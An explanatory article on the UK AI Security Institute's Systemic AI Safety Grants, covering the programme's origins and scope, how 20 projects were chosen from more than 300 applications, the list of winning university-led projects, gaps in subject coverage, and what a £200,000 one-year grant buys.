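# The UK AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety Grants and Challenge Fund: Awards to Universities

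## The institute, the £8.5 million and the idea of systemic AI safety

The Systemic AI Safety Grants are a UK government programme that pays researchers to study how society can protect itself from the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) once companies, public bodies and individuals are using it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government, runs the programme. Ministers promised up to £8.5 million for it in May 2024. The first £4 million went to 20 one-year projects, and universities led most of them. In March 2025 AISI opened a separate competition, the Challenge Fund, with £5 million for research on AI security and safety more broadly.

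### AISI and its change of name

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds it and its grants. The UK set it up in November 2023, the month it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. AISI describes its mission on its home page as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and says it has more than 100 technical staff. It is best known for testing frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, if possible before their developers release them. Companies share their models voluntarily, and AISI has no legal power to make them do so, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

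On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name was to reflect a concern with security risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that other DSIT schemes were already dealing with those two subjects.

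People disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described a significant departure from the 2023 mandate. The renaming came too late to shape the competition for the first round of grants. Applications had closed on 26 November 2024, and AISI had asked the winners to be ready to start on 5 February 2025, nine days before the Munich speech. Researchers had written their proposals for an AI Safety Institute, in response to a call that in some places did invite work on bias.

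### The announcement in Seoul

Michelle Donelan, Kyle's predecessor, announced the grants on 22 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea co-hosted. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, Shahar Avin and Christopher Summerfield would lead the programme from within AISI. Avin came on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where he was a researcher. CSER studies threats to the survival of humanity. Summerfield was already a research director at AISI. The programme's partners were UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

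The UK government's guidance, published the same day, had a slightly different title, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024). AISI expected to make about 20 exploratory or proof-of-concept grants and to invite larger bids afterwards. The word "fast" had been dropped by the time applications opened on 15 October 2024. The launch notice, the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, names two parts of UKRI as partners and no longer mentions the Alan Turing Institute.

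### Systemic safety and model safety

Systemic AI safety means protecting the social systems and infrastructure where people deploy AI, such as hospitals, courts, banks, power grids and the news. It differs from model safety, which means making the AI models themselves safer, for instance by testing them for harmful capabilities and adding technical safeguards. The AI Safety Institute drew this distinction in *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), its answers to applicants' questions, and presented the two as complementary.

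A guide for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, uses AI-generated misinformation to show which research was in scope. Applicants could study how to build users' trust in legitimate digital content, given that much of what AI produces is unreliable, but not how to fine-tune a model better (train it further on selected material) so that its answers are more often true. Donelan's department had used a similar example in Seoul, in which the eligible project would act on the platforms that spread fake images rather than the models that generate them.

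The two kinds of research may address the same harm, but they differ in where somebody intervenes. Cyber-attacks are another example, which the AI Security Institute used in its introduction to the programme. Testing a model can show how well it would help an attacker, while systemic work looks at how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such an attack and how to reduce that vulnerability, perhaps by using AI for defence.

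Systemic safety work has the practical attraction of depending less on developers. If readers can recognise a genuine news report, they have some protection against every model's fabrications, even when the developer took no precautions. A study of newsrooms or hospitals also doesn't usually need a developer's permission. AISI's testing does, as became plain in the autumn of 2026. In a letter published in September, AISI reported that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. The following month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

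The boundary is less clear than in the example. The guide also invited research on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on digital platforms with little supervision. One of its questions was how a model's awareness of its own situation, or its ability to modify itself, would affect the way agents deal with each other. Answering that would seem to require studying models closely, and so would developing better methods of checking AI tools in finance, which the guide also suggested. In such cases the rule about misinformation gives applicants only rough help.

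AISI called systemic AI safety an "emerging" field and pointed applicants to two older ones, sociotechnical research and safety science. Sociotechnical research considers a technology together with the people and institutions that use it, and AISI cited a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues on evaluating generative AI in this way. Safety science is the branch of engineering that studies how to make whole systems safe. One of the two main criteria for judging the first phase was whether the grant-holders and others came to share an understanding of what systemic AI safety is.

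### What the call assumed and what it asked for

The call looked two to five years ahead. AISI admitted in its guide that the future risks of AI were largely unknown, and offered five developments as plausible over that period:

- more sectors of the economy would take up AI models;
- models would become able to take actions on a user's behalf;
- they would get better at generating audio and video;
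- they might adapt more closely to each user's tastes and beliefs;
- models would more often interact with one another.

It was less interested, it told applicants, in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive.

That period began in October 2026, counting from October 2024, so a first check of the assumptions is possible. The second has held up well. That month Narayan argued for a "whole-society approach" to resilience and for preparation against serious incidents with autonomous AI systems, the Emirati news agency WAM reported in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that the development of AI might soon involve little or no human work, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). None of the five assumptions covers that possibility. A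 researcher who planned a project around them in 2024 probably expected AI to develop more slowly than it has.

Within the time limit the scope was very wide. Some of the suggested subjects cut across sectors:

- tools for monitoring how AI spreads through society and where it causes trouble;
- markets and insurance that put a price on AI risks;
- infrastructure for agents, such as identifiers and logs of their activity;
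- governance tools, including algorithms that work like circuit-breakers;
- over-reliance and under-reliance on AI.

AISI then listed a few questions for each of ten sectors, from democracy and the media to food, water and energy. Under emergency services it worried that AI might reinforce social biases, and under transport it asked about systemic biases in AI systems and their effects on urban planning. The call raised bias in these two sectors, and Kyle later took the subject out of the institute's focus.

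The guide includes one worked example of a research problem, which shows what AISI hoped to receive more clearly than the list does. The problem is how to classify and monitor people's reliance on AI for legal and medical information. Researchers had measured what models can do on legal and medical tests but had much less data on how people use the models in practice. Public bodies and industry associations lacked information on the extent of that use, standard measures of how much reliance is appropriate, and scenarios of how reliance might affect the way the two sectors work. A project could try to supply any of these, and AISI thought the same gaps existed in most other critical sectors.

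### Why AISI paid outsiders

AISI's first reason was that its own work had not focused on the systems around AI models, although it held that the risks depend partly on them. Up to May 2024 it had concentrated on how people might misuse models and how models might cause harm by accident. People who understand how a hospital buys software, or how a court tests evidence, are more likely to work in a university, a company or a charity than in a government team of AI specialists. AISI wanted to "crowdsource" ideas from them about how AI would affect their fields, how to measure those effects and which remedies to try first.

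It also wanted to create a research community, where hardly any existed, before more advanced models arrived. According to the official listing, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, the money was to go to groups of which AISI had "little awareness" or which it had so far underestimated. AISI planned to meet them regularly so that governments could take up new tools quickly. Grant-holders would own their intellectual property but had to make every reasonable effort to spread their findings and to release any software under an open-source licence.

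Ministers also gave an economic reason. Kyle wanted to speed up the adoption of AI to raise growth and improve public services, and he believed that this required public trust. Research that made AI safer at the point of use would help to earn that trust. This may be true, but the launch notice contains no evidence that a year of exploratory research changes what the public thinks of AI, and AISI did not include public trust among its main criteria for the first phase. Those criteria were a shared understanding of the field and whether the projects identified promising directions for larger grants in Phase 2, so the value of the first round depended largely on there being a second.

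### The money and the bodies that handled it

The October launch allocated £4 million of the £8.5 million to Phase 1, exactly enough for 20 grants at the maximum of £200,000. The rest would follow "in due course" as further phases opened. The Challenge Fund has its own budget, which ministers announced in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

| Budget | Amount | Date of announcement | Terms |
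|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI safety programme, in all | up to £8.5 million | 22 May 2024 | several phases |
| of which Phase 1 | £4 million | 15 October 2024 | about 20 projects of up to £200,000, for 12 months |
| of which left for later phases | £4.5 million (by subtraction) | no separate announcement at the launch | none at the launch |
| Challenge Fund (separate) | £5 million | 5 March 2025 | up to £200,000 per project, open to researchers worldwide |

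The government has since given AISI another £120 million in the autumn Budget of 2026, according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology industry's trade association, techUK. The whole systemic programme would come to about 7 per cent of that.

AISI had never run a grant scheme before, and it relied on two of the several funding bodies that make up UKRI. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) mainly funds university research in those fields, and Innovate UK funds innovation in business. They administered the review of applications and the awards, while AISI made the final decision on which projects to fund. The lead applicant had to work for an eligible organisation in the UK, and up to 30 per cent of a grant could go to partners abroad.

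Because the grants ran through UKRI, they also followed the usual British method of costing university research. A project's full economic cost is everything it costs the university, including salaries, equipment and a share of buildings and administration. Research councils usually pay 80 per cent of this, and the university pays the rest. In its answers to applicants, AISI explicitly applies the 80 per cent rate to subcontractors and to project partners' minor expenses, such as travel, and refers universities to EPSRC's guidance for their other costs.

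## How 20 projects were chosen from more than 300 applications

In answers to applicants' questions, the AI Safety Institute said that project leads and co-leads had to work for an organisation eligible for public research money. An organisation qualified if it was on UKRI's register of bodies that may apply for its grants, as universities are. A non-academic organisation could also qualify if it could legally receive a government subsidy and offered a research or innovation environment "of international standing". Businesses, charities and parts of government could therefore lead a project, and the Health and Safety Executive, the public regulator for workplace safety, was later among the winners.

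These rules excluded freelance researchers. In May 2024 the UK government had asked only that applicants be "associated with" a host organisation, but by October they had to be its employees. The test of international standing could also work against AISI's wish to find groups it knew little about, because a small charity unknown to government may do excellent work and still have trouble showing that its standing is international.

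Researchers abroad could join as co-leads, with their share capped at 30 per cent, or £60,000 at most. UKRI paid the whole grant to the British organisation, which passed on the foreign share and had to carry out its own checks on the partner. A co-lead abroad had to make a major intellectual contribution but could not take over the project if the British lead left. UKRI's policy on overseas co-leads did not extend to Innovate UK, so companies funded through Innovate UK apparently could not have overseas co-leads.

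The title given to a collaborator from a British company or charity affected whether they were paid. A "project partner" was expected to contribute money or help in kind and would normally receive nothing beyond minor expenses, while a subcontractor was paid for a specific piece of work. A charity that could not afford to work for free therefore had good reason to ask for a subcontract or to be named a co-lead.

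One person could lead only one application and co-lead one other, and the two together could not take up more than that person's full working time. If AISI enforced the rule, each of the 300-odd applications had a different lead. The AI Safety Institute's official listing was less clear. It allowed applicants only one bid "as the lead organisation", which a university's research office might have read as a limit on the whole university. But AISI's answers set no limit on applications from the same host, so a large university could submit many, while a charity with one suitable researcher could submit only one. The results are consistent with this reading, since Oxford leads three of the 20 projects, and Edinburgh and King's College London lead two each.

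### The application and its conditions

At the first stage AISI asked only for an approximate budget, which spared more than 200 rejected teams the work of costing a project in full. Teams that passed this first review, called the sift, then had to supply a detailed budget, describe what each partner would contribute, and provide the information UKRI needed for its financial and legal checks. AISI would notify these teams in mid-December and drop any that missed the 9 January deadline.

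Applicants could not change a proposal after submitting it, or resubmit one that they had withdrawn before review or that the administrators had rejected for serious errors. AISI held a webinar for applicants on 6 November 2024, three weeks into the six-week call. Besides money, winners could expect continuing support, computing resources where they needed them, and access to experts on AI and on particular sectors, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024), a notice on a business advice website.

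In return, the winners accepted closer supervision than a small research grant might seem to need. They had to report progress and spending every quarter, attend workshops and meetings with AISI, and write a final report. If spending departed from the agreed profile by more than 5 per cent, they had to tell their project officer immediately. UKRI would not pay for overruns, and it would grant extensions only in exceptional circumstances under equality law. A university that took three months to hire a researcher would therefore presumably have nine months left for the research. UKRI could also suspend a grant if the reports were late or poor.

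Grant-holders kept their intellectual property but had to publish their findings and release software as open source. An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and share the code, so a company that owned the copyright in its new tool would have little means of stopping a competitor from using it. This may have put off some businesses with a product to sell. Organisations that worked together had to agree who owned what, within subsidy law.

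UKRI could agree in writing to an exception. This would make sense in some cases, since some research on AI risks produces tools that are themselves risky. For example, one winning project studies how AI models work out where someone took a photograph, and software for measuring that danger might also help a stalker.

### What AISI looked for

The AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants that successful proposals would be "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable". The invitation in its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* lists the same criteria except "relevant". According to the official listing, priority would go to concrete approaches to significant systemic risks. AISI referred applicants to separate guidance for details. Neither its answers to applicants nor the official listing gives weights for the criteria, so applicants could not tell from these two documents whether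 a safe project of modest use would score higher than a risky one that might change how hospitals buy software.

AISI considered research "relevant" if it would do at least one of three things: describe how a part of society was vulnerable to frontier AI, produce data needed to deal with the problem, or propose and test a remedy. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* shows how to argue for relevance in its sample problem on legal and medical information, which lists gaps in earlier research, including the lack of numerical scenarios like those in climate science.

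The other three words conflict somewhat. An innovative idea is more likely to fail, and a team with only 12 months and no prospect of an extension had reason to promise something it already knew how to do. AISI interpreted "actionable" broadly enough to fund an Oxford project on AI and hard choices, a subject closer to philosophy than to the applied work the word seems to favour.

### From more than 300 applications to 20

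EPSRC and Innovate UK needed many reviewers at short notice and asked for volunteers. Their request, UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), went online the day the call opened and was addressed to researchers, businesses and charities as well as UKRI's regular reviewers. Volunteers filled in a survey and, if UKRI invited them, scored applications between 28 November and 5 December. The work would take each of them about three hours. AISI had told applicants that all assessors at this stage would come from outside AISI and UKRI.

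More than 150 reviewers cut more than 300 applications to a shortlist of 82, according to *Strengthening AI resilience*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) announcement of the winners. An expert panel then assessed the shortlist for merit and potential impact. Its chair was Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, whom AISI also describes as an EPSRC member. AISI chose the 20 winners based on the panel's advice.

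| Stage | Applications considered | Applications successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sift by outside reviewers | more than 300 | 82 | at most 27% |
| Panel and AISI's final choice | 82 | 20 | 24% |
| Whole competition | more than 300 | 20 | at most 6.7% |

AISI gave only a lower bound for the number of applications, so the first and last rates are upper limits. About one application in four passed each stage. The sift removed at least 219 applications, and the later stage removed 62. AISI did not break the figures down by type of applicant, so outsiders cannot calculate whether companies and charities did better or worse than universities. UKRI had reserved the right to publish anonymous totals of this kind.

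As a rough estimate, if UKRI divided exactly 300 applications equally among 150 reviewers, and each reviewer spent the expected three hours, the sift took 450 hours, or 60 working days of seven and a half hours, and each application received an hour and a half in total. If two people read each application, each reviewer had four to read and 45 minutes for each. If three did, each reviewer had six to read and half an hour for each. That is enough time to read and score a short proposal, but not to check whether somebody has already done the research. The true number of hours may well be higher, since reviewers often take longer than organisers expect.

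The 450 hours, which exclude the panel's time, come to 22.5 hours for each grant. AISI did not give the size of the panel or the length of its meetings. Discussing each of 82 applications for ten minutes would take almost 14 hours, or about two working days. The members would also have had to read the applications first.

On these assumptions, each sift reviewer read four to six applications out of 300, possibly from subjects as far apart as telecoms and law. A strict reviewer's six out of ten could mean the same as a lenient reviewer's eight. Whether an application near the cut-off got through would therefore have depended a good deal on which reviewers read it.

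### Drawing lots

One possible answer to this problem is partial randomisation, which means deciding some cases by lot. AISI told applicants in its rules that it might do this in the sift. Funders who use this method usually have reviewers score every application first. They then put the best through, reject the worst, and draw lots among those in the middle, where they do not trust the scores to separate applications.

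Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 300 applications were clearly good and 180 clearly too weak. The other 70 would then enter a draw for the remaining 32 places on a shortlist of 82, each with a 46 per cent chance. Under AISI's rule, the draw would have decided which of these applications went to the panel, not which received grants. The panel assessed every shortlisted application against all the criteria.

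The case for a lottery is that a small difference in scores is weak evidence that one proposal is better than another. If two reviewers read each application, and marks for the same proposal have a standard deviation of one point, the average marks of two equally good proposals will differ by half a point or more about six times in ten. A funder that chooses between them by score is in effect running a lottery without telling the applicants. An open draw at least gives a newcomer the same chance as a famous laboratory with the same marks, which would have suited AISI's aim of funding people it had overlooked.

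There are also good arguments against a lottery. Even noisy scores contain some information, which a draw ignores within the middle group. The borders of that group depend on the same scores, so an application can miss the draw by bad luck just as it can miss a shortlist. Adding a third or fourth reader would reduce the noise directly, though it would require more reviewing. A lottery would not by itself reduce the time people spend writing applications. A minister may also find it hard to explain to a losing team, or to Parliament, why public money was awarded partly by chance.

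Other funders have tried partial randomisation. The Research on Research Institute, which studies research and its funding, has compiled a catalogue of trials, and in February 2025 it scheduled a session on the method at the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Its references include a 2021 report by Woods and Wilsdon on why funders draw lots. But funders' reasons are weak evidence on the main question, whether applications chosen by lot turn out worse than those chosen by rank. A funder has to follow both groups for years to find out.

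If AISI had picked some applications by lottery in the sift, the panel could have assessed them alongside the top-ranked ones without knowing which were which. AISI could then have compared the marks and had a partial answer within weeks. There is no record of whether it held a lottery. Its announcement attributes the shortlist to the reviewers and does not mention one, and its earlier wording did not commit it to holding one.

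UKRI has since tried another way to cope with a shortage of reviewers, called distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. In its guidelines for a competition on sustainable AI technologies, UKRI (2026) argues that applicants already know the subject and the criteria, and that sharing the work relieves its regular reviewers. It acknowledges that reviewing is a burden for junior researchers and people who work part-time, and lets other members of their team do it instead. More reviewers would have helped with AISI's sift, but the method adds work for applicants, most of whom will not receive funding.

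### The time of the losers

More than 280 teams wrote a proposal and got no grant. AISI published no estimate of how long this took them. If each rejected bid took five working days, counting everyone who contributed, the total was 1,400 days, or more than six years of one person's work at 220 days a year. That is 70 days of work on rejected bids for each grant awarded, and about 23 times the reviewers' 60 days. Even at two days a bid, the rejected teams would have spent more than nine times as long as the reviewers. On either assumption, applicants spent most of the time that went into the selection, and no budget for the programme includes that time.

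AISI somewhat reduced the work of applying by putting off the detailed budgets. The time spent on unsuccessful applications was also arguably not all wasted, since people who write a proposal clarify their ideas and find collaborators, and some will win money elsewhere. The clarification questions for *The Alignment Project*, a later AISI funding programme, include whether unsuccessful applicants from the first systemic phase may reuse their applications.

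AISI could also reply that it wanted to crowdsource ideas, and that 300 proposals from people in different fields contain many, whether or not they win. This would be a good defence if AISI had shared what it learned. An anonymous summary of which risks applicants thought most urgent, and which sectors nobody wanted to study, would have been useful to unsuccessful applicants and other funders. The announcement of the winners contains no such summary.

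The waste is also hard to defend because it was foreseeable. AISI told applicants that it expected high demand, and it had set almost no limits on subject. With £4 million for about 20 grants, every extra application lowered everyone's chances. A one-page first round would have let AISI turn most people down after they had done much less work. It adopted something like this in its next competition, the Challenge Fund, where applicants begin with an expression of interest, as described in the AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

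### AISI's final say

AISI, a government body, chose the projects after two rounds of outside review. British research councils normally follow the Haldane principle, a convention under which ministers leave the choice of individual research projects to experts, so that governments cannot reward research that suits them. AISI is part of DSIT, a ministry that wants the country to adopt AI faster. Some of the proposed research concerned the government's own use of AI, so AISI had an interest in the results.

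A government department that pays for research to inform its own policy arguably has a better claim to choose the projects than a minister who interferes with a research council. AISI said from the start that it would decide, based on the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives. It also had a legitimate reason to depart from a strict ranking. It wanted to learn about many parts of society, and a panel that judges proposals one at a time will produce a balanced set only by luck. The top 20 applications might have included six on misinformation and none on transport.

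The results give some reassurance, because AISI funded studies of AI in local government and in judicial decision-making, either of which could produce findings that ministers dislike. But readers would also need to know what AISI turned down, and it announced the winners without giving the panel's ranking or the number of projects the panel had recommended. It may have followed the advice exactly or passed over several of the panel's favourites. AISI could have answered most of the objection, without embarrassing any applicant, by publishing how many times it departed from the ranking, with a sentence explaining each departure.

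The same lack of detail makes the Alan Turing Institute's position harder to judge. The government had named the institute as a partner in May 2024. On the day of the announcement, Carter's *UK putting £8.5m into research that helps protect society from AI risks* quoted Helen Margetts, a researcher at the institute, who called the funding of AI safety "vital". The following year, when it was no longer listed as a partner, the institute received one of the 20 grants, for a project on disinformation during security incidents. The guide for applicants had also linked, in its section on democracy and the media, to a report on AI and election interference from the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security.

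None of this shows that the Turing Institute had an unfair advantage. It is an obvious candidate for such work, and any guide to the field would be expected to include the national institute for AI. Such ties are common in a small field. Shahar Avin, for example, came from Cambridge to help lead the programme, and Cambridge leads another of the winning projects. Fairness depends on whether people with a connection to an applicant stood aside when that application was considered.

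AISI's answers to applicants contain no specific rule on conflicts of interest. In them, AISI expects reviewers to uphold the principles of peer review and links to EPSRC's statement of those principles. It also excludes AISI and UKRI staff from the sift. That exclusion would not have covered employees of the Turing Institute or of any university with an application in the competition. The answers also do not include what AISI staff had to declare before they made the final choice.

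## Who received the first 20 awards, for how much and on what

The AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the lead, organisation and title of each of the 20 winning projects. It also described seven themes that the projects covered, but did not say which projects belonged to which theme. The table below assigns projects to themes by comparing their titles with AISI's descriptions. Most of the matches are easy because AISI's description of a theme often just paraphrases two or three project titles.

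| Theme | Leads | Organisations | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer decisions | Nick Hawes, Ruth Chang | University of Oxford | Choices in which neither option is better |
| Workers | Caitlin Bentley, Gordon Meadow, David Wavell | King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics | Skills of people who operate machines alongside AI |
| Workers | Gina Neff | Queen Mary University of London | Countering AI risks in the workplace |
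| Workers | Brian Sheil, Jennifer Schooling, Maya Indira Ganesh | University of Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin University | Safe and ethical use of AI in the public sector |
| Misinformation | Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva, Sam Stockwell | Alan Turing Institute | Disinformation during security incidents |
| Misinformation | Michael Bronstein, Reihaneh Rabbany, Shenyang Huang | University of Oxford, McGill University, Mila | AI agents and the truth of information |
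| High-stakes fields | Alexander Serb, Themis Prodromakis | University of Edinburgh | Investment strategies |
| High-stakes fields | Farhana Ferdousi Liza, Shoaib Ahmed, Katherine Deane | University of East Anglia, University of Sussex Business School | Resilience and accountability |
| High-stakes fields | Haris Shuaib | Newton's Tree | Oversight of language models in clinical care |
| High-stakes fields | John Keers, Jun Liu, Niall McCarroll | Ulster University | AI agents in judicial decisions (£200,000) |
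| High-stakes fields | Carl Macrae | University of Nottingham | Investigating and learning from AI incidents |
| High-stakes fields | Martin Thomson, Richard Waine | Health and Safety Executive, Emlyn Square | AI in high-hazard environments |
| High-stakes fields | Qian Lu, Vasile Palade, Huw Davis | Coventry University | Synthetic data for self-driving vehicles |
| Infrastructure | Adel Bibi, Philip Torr, Adam Mahdi | University of Oxford | Safety of agents that operate computers |
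| Infrastructure | Marios Kogias, Hamed Haddadi | Imperial College London | Running AI models confidentially |
| Infrastructure | Syed A. R. Zaidi, Zeinab Nizami, Maryam Hafeez | University of Leeds | AI agents in telecoms |
| Privacy | Mark McGill, Richard Jones, Tanaya Guha | University of Glasgow, University of Edinburgh | AI in smart wearable devices |
| Privacy | Shoaib Ehsan, Jack Stilgoe, Michael Milford | University of Southampton, University College London, Queensland University of Technology | Working out where someone took a photograph |
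| Interaction of agents | Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle, Shay B. Cohen | University of Edinburgh | Agents in competitive and cooperative games |
| Interaction of agents | Yali Du | King's College London | Cooperation among generative agents |

AISI's announcement gives no individual amounts, only the limit of £200,000. The only exact figure in the table is from Ulster University, which reports £200,000 in funding for its project.

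Ulster also gives the total number of applications as 451, while AISI wrote "over 300". The two figures are compatible, and the difference might be applications that UKRI rejected before review. If 451 is right, the overall success rate was 4.4 per cent. AISI's figure implies only that it was below 6.7 per cent.

### The winning organisations

A university is listed first in 17 of the 20 entries. Oxford is first in three, Edinburgh and King's College London in two each, and ten other universities in one each. The other three entries start with the Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and Newton's Tree, a company that helps hospitals introduce and monitor AI.

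The organisation listed first does not necessarily lead the project, since AISI calls everyone in the list a project lead. Thirteen entries name only one organisation. In another, Oxford must be the lead because the rules required a British one and its partners, McGill University and the AI research institute Mila, are both in Montreal. In the other six, a British organisation listed later might lead. Only one of those six, at King's, combines a university with companies, so universities lead at least 16 projects whatever the order means.

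The order of the people is less reliable. AISI puts Nick Hawes, a roboticist, before Ruth Chang, a philosopher, on the Oxford project about hard choices. But according to the University of Oxford's *The Parity Model*, an article from its law faculty, Chang leads the project and Hawes is co-lead. Its engineering department, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, describes the two as co-leading it. (The same article mistakes AISI's list of winners for a national strategy, so it is not the best authority on the details.)

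AISI's list is a better record of which organisations won than of who did the research. It omits some of the people working on the Ulster project. Ulster University's *Exploring Agentic AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) names John McCord as research lead and Vimal Dwivedi as co-investigator. The Cambridge team also includes Kwadwo Oti-Sarpong and Viviana Bastidas, according to the University of Cambridge's *Advancing ethically informed socio-technical safety of AI systems in the public sector*, in which Oti-Sarpong explains the project.

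Members of the Russell Group, an association of 24 large research universities, lead 14 of the 17 university-led projects. East Anglia, Ulster and Coventry lead the other three. No Welsh university leads a project. This looks like a fairly conventional distribution of research money for a programme meant to find overlooked groups, though well-known universities can have overlooked groups too, and the Ulster team belongs to a centre that the university had only recently set up. The reviewers may have favoured large universities, or large universities may have submitted most of the good proposals.

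Seven projects involve more than one organisation, and two of those have partners abroad, in Canada and Australia. AISI had said it particularly valued projects combining academic, industrial and civil society experts. The King's project with Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics stands out by that standard, because most of the other joint projects link universities with each other.

### Subjects with and without an award

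AISI's guide for applicants had suggested 15 subjects, ten of them individual sectors, so 20 grants were unlikely to cover them all. Agents were the most common subject, mentioned in six of the 20 titles. Funding this work in early 2025 was sensible, given how quickly developers have since deployed agents.

Insurance is the most surprising gap in the awards. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* included it under two headings, with questions about how insurers could price both continuing harm to particular communities and rare catastrophes. The only finance award went to the Edinburgh project on investment strategies, whose title does not mention insurance. A study of how insurers price AI risk would have suited a small one-year grant because it needs economists and data more than equipment.

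No award went to biosecurity either. The guide had suggested tools to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or to identify new pathogens early. The one obvious health project, at Newton's Tree, is about language models in clinical care rather than biosecurity. AISI works on biological weapons risks itself, so it may have seen less need to fund outside work on them, although defences such as screening differ from testing what a model knows.

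No title mentions food, water or energy. The HSE's project comes closest, since "high-hazard environments" could include energy plants. But the guide described a broader risk, that AI would encourage companies to centralise production and control, so that one failure or attack would do more damage. Researchers could assess safety at a hazardous site without considering how many other sites use the same system.

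The guide also included AI tools that detect and respond to cyber-attacks among the hoped-for projects. The three infrastructure projects are about making AI systems secure, which is useful but different from using AI to defend a hospital or a power company. The gap is odd because AISI had used that kind of defence to explain what systemic safety means. For emergency services, the Turing Institute's project on disinformation and public disorder comes closest, but it is about what people read during a crisis, while the guide covered AI tools that the services themselves use.

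The titles don't make clear whether AISI funded two more suggestions. AISI lists education among the high-stakes fields that the winners cover, but no title mentions it. The East Anglia and Sussex project on accountability might be the education project, since every other project in that group has a clearer subject. The guide's worked example, people's reliance on AI for legal and medical information, has no direct match. AISI funded one legal and one clinical project, but their titles are about judges and clinical systems, whereas the example was largely about chatbots that give advice.

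Some awards went to subjects that the guide had not listed, which the rules allowed because AISI had invited applicants to propose other problems. The guide did not name privacy as a field of its own, but two projects are about it. Local government was not among the ten sectors, and Chang's theory of hard choices would be difficult to place under any of the 15 headings.

The gaps may reflect a lack of good applications or AISI's own preferences, and the list of winners does not show which. If good applications were lacking, a funder planning another round could approach insurers or water companies directly.

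AISI also spread its money thinly. The seven projects on high-stakes fields each cover a different subject, so if the Ulster team reaches a surprising conclusion about judges, no other project in the group can test it. That may be acceptable in a first survey of a field, but it means each result depends heavily on one team's choice of method.

### What £200,000 buys in 12 months

It matters a great deal to a university whether the £200,000 limit applied to a project's full economic cost or to the sum that AISI would pay. Research councils often set limits on the full cost. For example, UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, a call for research on explaining how AI systems reach their results, allows a full cost of up to £602,500, of which UKRI pays 80 per cent, or £482,000. If AISI's limit worked the same way, a university would have received at most £160,000.

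In its answers to applicants, the AI Safety Institute called £200,000 the "budget limit" without saying whether it meant a project's full cost or the sum paid. The sum paid is more likely. If the limit applied to full cost, AISI would have paid at most £160,000 at the usual 80 per cent rate, but Ulster said it received £200,000. Twenty payments of £160,000 would also have left £800,000 of the first phase's £4 million unspent. Neither argument is conclusive, because a press office may quote a limit as if it were the award. At the 80 per cent rate, a payment of £200,000 would support a project with a full cost of £250,000.

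The sample budget below covers both readings. It assumes that a postdoctoral researcher (a researcher who has finished a doctorate) earns £42,000 a year, fairly typical British university pay in 2025. Pension and national insurance add 28 per cent. Three senior academics, each on £75,000 plus the same 28 per cent, together contribute a fifth of one person's year. Buildings and administration cost £60,000 for each full-time year of research. These figures are round assumptions, not one university's published rates, and the charge for buildings and administration in particular varies a good deal.

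| Item | If £200,000 was the sum paid | If £200,000 was the full cost |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researchers | £80,640 (one and a half posts) | £53,760 (one post) |
| Senior academics | £19,200 | £19,200 |
| Buildings and administration | £102,000 | £72,000 |
| Computing, travel, workshops and other costs | £48,160 | £55,040 |
| **Full economic cost** | **£250,000** | **£200,000** |
| Grant, at 80 per cent | £200,000 | £160,000 |
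| University's share | £50,000 | £40,000 |

On these figures, a grant paid for one or one and a half junior researchers, a little of their professors' time, and about £50,000 of other costs. If the rate for buildings and administration rose by £10,000, that £50,000 would shrink by £17,000 in the first case and £12,000 in the second.

The budget left little room for partners. A project could spend up to £60,000 on partners abroad, but this was more than the whole of the last flexible budget line, so a project that spent the maximum would have had to cut all or part of a UK post. A team that needed to train or test large models would also have struggled without the computing resources that AISI offered.

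### Whether a year was long enough

The obvious objection to these grants is that they were too short. Hiring can take several of the 12 months, and good candidates may prefer a three-year contract. Journals often take six months or longer to review a paper, so when the reviewers' comments arrive, the grant has probably stopped paying the person who would answer them.

This favours teams that already have people. The Oxford project on hard choices, for example, could call on a postdoctoral engineer, a student, and engineers and researchers from the manufacturer Dyson and the AI company Google DeepMind. A small organisation that had to hire its first AI specialist would have been at a disadvantage.

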